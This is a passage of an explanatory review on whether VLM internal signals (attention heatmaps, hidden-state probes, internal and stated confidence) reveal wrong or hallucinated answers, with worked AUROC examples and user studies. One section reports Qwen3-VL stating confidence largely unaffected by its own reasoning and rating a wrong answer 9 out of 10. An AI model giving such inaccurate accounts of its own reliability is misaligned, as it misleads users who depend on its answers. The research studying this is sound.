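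Each participant judged 80 images, 20 with each of four displays: the advice alone, or the advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The heatmap came from the part of the model that classifies the image. A separate part generated the explanation from the image and the predicted finding. The advice was right 70% of the time in every condition, although participants believed they were working with four different systems.

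Overall, the displays made no significant difference to accuracy. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. As in earlier experiments, people's preferences did not reliably match what helped them. They liked text best and heatmaps least, and thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

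The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. A good explanation for right advice or a poor one for wrong advice pointed participants towards the right decision. In these cases, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 7.1 points over text alone and 4.5 points over heatmaps alone. When a 
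good explanation came with wrong advice or a poor one with right advice, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. A doctor using the system wouldn't know whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice.

Helpful cases might be more common in practice than in this study. Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover the full range of explanation quality fairly evenly, but wrong advice normally comes with poorer explanations. The participants were also not specialist radiologists, who might read the same heatmaps differently.

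Specialists have harshly criticized heatmaps in other work. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports that radiologists found the heatmaps for a model that diagnoses a muscle disease too broad and sometimes in the wrong place. Of seven clinicians asked about the model, five distrusted it completely and two tended to distrust it. The model doesn't answer questions, and their distrust may have been reasonable, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps helped them judge individual diagnoses. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that only a few studies have collected clinicians' views on explainable models.

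Blind users can't see a heatmap, so any internal state would have to reach them as text, sound or touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* describes ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind people explore an image by touch in several layers of detail. Its users became more sceptical of AI errors. A spoken warning based on an internal state could have a similar effect. Mann and colleagues advise against basing such signals on how sharply focused an attention map is, because in the models they tested, sharpness carried almost no information about whether the answer was correct.

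## Tests without users: which internal signals go with correct answers

Displaying an internal state can help users judge answers only if that state differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers can test this without users by running a model on questions with known answers, recording the state each time and measuring how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The sharpness of a VLM's attention is almost useless for telling them apart. Probes on hidden vectors do very well on simple questions about which objects are in a photograph, but less well on more varied questions.

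### How to score a signal

Some signals come straight from a formula, such as the entropy of an attention map. A probe needs training first. Researchers collect the hidden vectors from one layer for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight for every number in the vector. The simplest kind of probe then estimates the chance that a new answer is right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

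where h is the hidden vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With an invented vector of (2, 1), weights of (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum w·h + b is 1, and the probe's estimate is 73%.

Success is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless signal gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

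AUROC can be roughly converted to the normalised accuracy used for people. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, accepting every answer that scores above the best cut-off gives a normalised accuracy of about 88% when the AUROC is 0.95 and about 67% when it is 0.74.

### Sharp attention is a poor guide

Mann and colleagues tested whether focused attention is a sign of a correct answer in three openly available VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They used 1,000 questions from POPE about whether a given object is in a photograph. These came from its hardest version, where the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. They also used 2,000 questions about counting and positions, 90 open-ended questions, and 5,000 questions each from VQAv2 (a later version of Agrawal and colleagues' dataset) and TextVQA.

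One test measured the sharpness of each layer's averaged attention map in two ways. The first was entropy, which is low when a few patches have most of the attention. The second was the number of separate areas formed by the patches with the most attention. On a pooled set of 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas. The confidence intervals rule out a correlation stronger than about 0.05 in either direction.

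On POPE alone, where every question is about an object, AUROC was still between 0.501 and 0.505 for all three models. Testing POPE separately matters because pooling different kinds of questions could hide opposite patterns. For example, sharp attention might go with correct answers to questions about a cup but with wrong answers to questions about the weather.

Attention contains some information about errors. A neural network that Mann and colleagues trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. That network took 18,432 numbers as input for each question, so a user looking at a single averaged map is unlikely to see the same pattern.

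The models also depend on the regions they attend to. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma, although the paper gives no figure for masking random patches. A region can therefore affect the answer even though the sharpness of the attention map does not predict whether the answer is correct.

### Probes on hidden vectors

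The table gives the AUROC of several signals on POPE.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best single layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

For the third signal, agreement, Mann and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times and recorded the share of the most common answer. Agreement works for all three models but takes ten times as much computing as the probe, which needs only one run. The probe was much better than any other signal for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but slightly worse than agreement for PaliGemma.

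The choice of layer makes a large difference. For LLaVA, a simple probe on the last layer scored only 0.620. Mann and colleagues picked the best layer using separate validation questions, so they couldn't choose one that just happened to do well on the test questions.

The highest scores still need some caution. The researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing, which would be about 200 POPE questions. Qwen2-VL gets 87.4% of POPE questions right, so its score of 0.971 may depend on about 25 wrong answers.

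A probe can also score well above chance on yes/no questions just by detecting which answer the model is about to give. Suppose a model correctly says "yes" for all of 40 objects that are present, but also says "yes" for 10 of 40 that are absent. All its errors are "yes" answers, so a probe that only recognised that a "yes" was coming would have an AUROC of 0.71. Mann and colleagues don't compare their probes with this baseline. It couldn't produce a score of 0.95 in this example, but it could account for part of such a score.

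The probes had a much smaller advantage on the other datasets. They beat the plain answer probability in only seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Four of these were with LLaVA and two with PaliGemma, which implies that Qwen2-VL's probe did better only on POPE. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the answer probability had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the probe. VQAv2's questions are closer than POPE's to what people ask in practice, so for two of the three models an ordinary confidence bar may be as good a signal as a probe.

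### The dog's collar

In one example from Mann and colleagues, PaliGemma is shown a photograph of a dog with a collar and asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?" It answers "no", although its attention forms a single bright area on the dog and is among the sharpest 15% in the data. The logit lens shows the score for "yes" rising relative to "no" in the first ten layers and then falling, until "no" scores much higher at layer 14. The probe correctly marks the answer as unreliable.

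Mann and colleagues' explanation is that attention shows which features the model retrieved from the image, not whether it interpreted them correctly. PaliGemma retrieved the right part of the image but misread it, so its heatmap would look convincing. However, the model gave "no" a probability of only 0.546, close to even odds, so a confidence bar would also have warned the user.

For LLaVA, the researchers add that the attention map is out of date by the time the answer forms. Attention sharpens at layer 2 and then changes little for about 28 layers, but the correct answer starts to score higher than the alternatives only around layer 21. This delay can't explain the example of the dog's collar, because PaliGemma doesn't follow the same pattern.

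A model can give a wrong answer a high probability even when its attention map suggests the right one. When asked how many baseball players were in an image of three, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92, although its attention formed three separate areas. A user who saw the attention map might notice the mismatch. When the model answered such questions several times, it often switched between "Four" and "Three", which would also have been a warning.

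### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe may pick up information that the model does not use to answer. To test this, Mann and colleagues switched off the neurons (positions in the hidden vector) that contributed most to the probe's output. In LLaVA, switching off the top five neurons of one late layer lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, while switching off five random ones left accuracy unchanged. Most of the loss came from questions about identifying objects, where accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%.

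In the other two models, switching off about half the neurons in a layer at random lowered accuracy by at most one point. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates the relevant information in a few neurons and that the other two models spread it widely. The evidence for LLaVA is weak, since a drop of two points on 200 questions is only four answers. A signal can still help users even if it doesn't cause the errors it warns of.

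### Predicting an error before the model answers

Probes can work before the model generates a word. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained them to predict whether a VLM would hallucinate, meaning that its answer would include something false or unsupported by the image. They used eight VLMs and 10,000 questions from six datasets, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the correct ones. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a sample of 200.

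The probes used hidden vectors from three points in the process. Probes on the output of the vision encoder, which contains no information about the question, had an average AUROC of 0.69, so some photographs are evidently harder than others, whatever the question. Probes on the last image token also averaged 0.69. Probes on the last token of the question, where the model has combined image and text, averaged 0.87 and reached 0.93 for Gemma 3.

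An assistant could use such a score to decline a risky question or pass it to a stronger model. The probe itself takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds. But the scores were least reliable on questions about time and video, where users most need a warning because the models hallucinated most often (on 46.9% of questions). The average AUROC for these questions was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. It was 0.694 for the next most error-prone type, questions about a person's identity or outside knowledge.

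### Internal confidence

Other signals need no training. One is the "internal confidence" that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their logit-lens heatmaps, the highest probability that the name of an object o reaches in any patch i at any layer l:

c(o) = max over l and i of p(o | hₗ(kᵢ))

If "dog" reaches 0.62 in one patch at layer 22 and less everywhere else, the internal confidence in "dog" is 0.62.

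In one study, researchers had LLaVA and InstructBLIP describe 5,000 photographs and checked whether internal confidence separated the real objects in the descriptions from the invented ones. Internal confidence raised AUROC by 45% for LLaVA and 50% for InstructBLIP compared with the word's output probability. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, gains that large are possible only if output probability scored below 0.7. In a later comparison by another team, output probability scored higher, and the advantage of internal confidence shrank to six or seven points.

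Showing users this number under the name "internal confidence" could mislead them. When Jiang and colleagues used it to remove invented objects from LLaVA's descriptions, they treated an object as invented only if its internal confidence was below 0.1. Someone who saw "15% confidence" would surely doubt the object, although this rule would not treat it as invented.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the amount of attention to the image rather than its sharpness. While a model generates a word, part of its attention goes to the image and the rest to text. The researchers added up the image's share over layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA, averaged over heads. Words for real objects tended to have higher totals than words for invented ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.74, somewhat better than internal confidence on the same data. A heatmap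 doesn't show this total if its brightest point is always scaled to full brightness.

### Seven detectors under changed conditions

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven signals for detecting invented objects in six vision-language models' descriptions of 5,000 photographs. Two are "black-box" methods, which need only the model's output probabilities, and five are "white-box" methods, which need access to its hidden vectors or attention. The paper also includes a deliberately naive rule that uses only how late in the description the object appears.

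| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | Probability of the word | 0.703 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over possible words | 0.719 |
| Internal confidence | Logit-lens labels of the patches | 0.762 |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between hidden vectors of the word and the patches | 0.732 |
| GLSim | The same, plus similarity to the end of the prompt | 0.795 |
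| SVAR | Attention to the image (the 2024 measure above) | 0.813 |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words of the description | 0.812 |
| Position of the word | How late the object appears | 0.797 |

The naive rule, which uses neither the image nor any internal state, did almost as well as the best detectors. Large, obvious objects tend to come first in a VLM's output and small, doubtful ones later, so objects that appear later are more often hallucinated.

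To test whether the detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the description. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text of a similar kind, which removed their content but kept the object late in the description. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the resulting change in scores for SVAR, 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal confidence did not change because it depends only on the image patches.

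They then gave the detectors a blank grey image with the original description. A detector that depends on the image should fail completely. The two black-box methods and internal confidence failed, but SVAR and PAS performed nearly as well as before.

The weakness showed when the researchers changed the task slightly, telling LLaVA to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Invented objects then appeared much earlier, and SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance. The request is realistic, since a blind user may well want to know about small things on the floor before the sofa.

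The white-box methods' lead also came from one kind of error. Models still mention some invented objects when the image is blank, so these errors must come from language patterns, such as mentioning a fork after a plate. All five white-box methods detected these errors better than the black-box methods did. The black-box methods were about as good at detecting errors that depended on the image.

Combining the signals helped because they fail in different ways. A classifier that used all seven signals and word position reached an AUROC of 0.89 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with about 0.83 for position alone.

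These results come from descriptions, not answers to questions. A one-word answer has no late words, so detectors that rely on word position can't work on it, and Chen and colleagues expect such methods to be less usable for short answers. SVAR's AUROC of 0.81 therefore may not hold for VQA.

### Confidence that a model states in words

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) points out that this may be the only way with closed models that return only text. Stated confidence is output, like a written explanation, and the model may produce it without drawing on its reasoning.

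In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL. They asked the model to describe the image, reason, answer and then state its confidence from 0 to 10. They also tested a version that another team had trained to state more accurate confidence scores.

First, they replaced parts of what the model had written. In the smaller Qwen3-VL model, the confidence scores stayed almost unchanged in about 40% of cases when the image description was replaced, and in 58% to 72% when the final answer was replaced. Changes to the reasoning had more effect. The scores were even less sensitive in the version with confidence training, where 82% to 90% of new descriptions left them almost unchanged.

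Next, they hid growing portions of the reasoning from the model before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. Finally, they measured the model's confidence just before and just after it wrote things like "wait" or "let me recheck", and found no consistent drop. In one case, the model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

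Confidence training still made the scores more useful. Across ten datasets, mostly of mathematical problems, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.432 to 0.116 for the smaller model, and AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.764. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve this by learning how often it gets questions of a given difficulty right, without checking its work on the current question. Such a score could still help a user, but "9 out of 10" doesn't necessarily mean that the model has checked its reasoning and found it sound.

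Their results for A-OKVQA, the dataset of everyday questions from He and colleagues' user study, show why calibration isn't enough. Before any confidence training, the smaller model's stated confidence was off by an average of only 0.022. But its AUROC was 0.584, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is close to the earlier example of a user who feels 70% sure of every answer.

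### From POPE to other questions

The best probe results come from POPE, which is unusually easy for probes. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average of 99.0% on it by a related measure and calls this near saturation. In *VIB-Probe* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained and tested a separate plain hidden-state probe on each of several datasets. Averaged over four VLMs, the AUROC was 0.94 on POPE, 0.72 on invented objects in captions, and 0.75 on AMBER, which also covers attributes and relations between objects.

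Those figures are for probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on POPE and used it on detailed descriptions, its performance fell by 32.4%. Rotating the POPE images, blurring them or changing their brightness lowered the plain probe's AUROC for LLaVA from 0.95 to 0.77. The AUROC of their own method, which compresses the outputs of all attention heads into a short vector before classifying them, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.89. These drops matter for blind users, who can't check whether a photograph is sharp.

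Probes on text-only models also transfer poorly between datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, although probes trained directly on each of those sets did well. Each dataset therefore contained a usable signal, but in a different direction in the space of hidden vectors. The paper recommends training on several datasets at once.

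A probe also needs labelled answers from the model it will monitor, because another model's hidden vectors may have a different length and arrangement. Collecting and labelling these answers can take a lot of work. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected about 92,000 answers from six VLMs. Two AI models labelled every word as supported by the image or not, and people reviewed the roughly one in six answers where the two disagreed.

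The test measures F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words the detector catches.

| Method | Average F1 over five VLMs |
|---|---|
| Probability or entropy of each word | 24–26% |
| Most hidden-state probes | 53–58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash checking the answer | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol checking the answer | 71% |

The probes found far more than the output probabilities did, but a strong outside model did better even without access to the internal states. GPT-6.1 Sol helped write the labels, which may have inflated its score, but Gemini had no part in writing them. An outside check requires sending the user's photograph to a second, larger model, while a probe adds almost no computation.

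Shi and colleagues also found a way to reuse a probe on another model without new labels. They trained the probe on LLaVA, then had both models process the same answers to learn a conversion from the other model's hidden vectors to LLaVA's. The reused probe scored about two or three points lower than purpose-built probes on two models, and 7 to 12 points lower on two newer ones.

### Would users judge better with a probe's score?

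No published study appears to have shown people a hidden-state probe's score for a VLM's answers. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues' combined score, which doesn't use the answering model's internal states, and Ray and colleagues' error maps, which are images rather than scores.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that users would benefit. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a probe correctly classifies 88% of both right and wrong answers. The probe would flag 88 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 108 of the 900 right ones. More than half of its warnings would be false, and a user who noticed this might start to ignore them. A user who instead rejected every flagged answer would lose 108 right answers to avoid 88 wrong ones.

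The opposite mistake is to trust every answer that carries no warning. Over-reliance on the scores is one of the risks that He and colleagues list for their own system. Mann and colleagues warn that someone could present answers that pass a probe as established fact, although even an AUROC of 0.95 leaves many errors.

A probe's score also doesn't explain why an answer is doubtful. In the example of the dog's collar, the user would learn that "no" is doubtful, but not that the model had found the dog and misread its neck. A sighted user could look again, while a blind user might take another photograph without knowing whether the problem was the lighting, the angle or the model. Word-level detectors like those in *HalluWord* would at least show which part of a longer answer to doubt.
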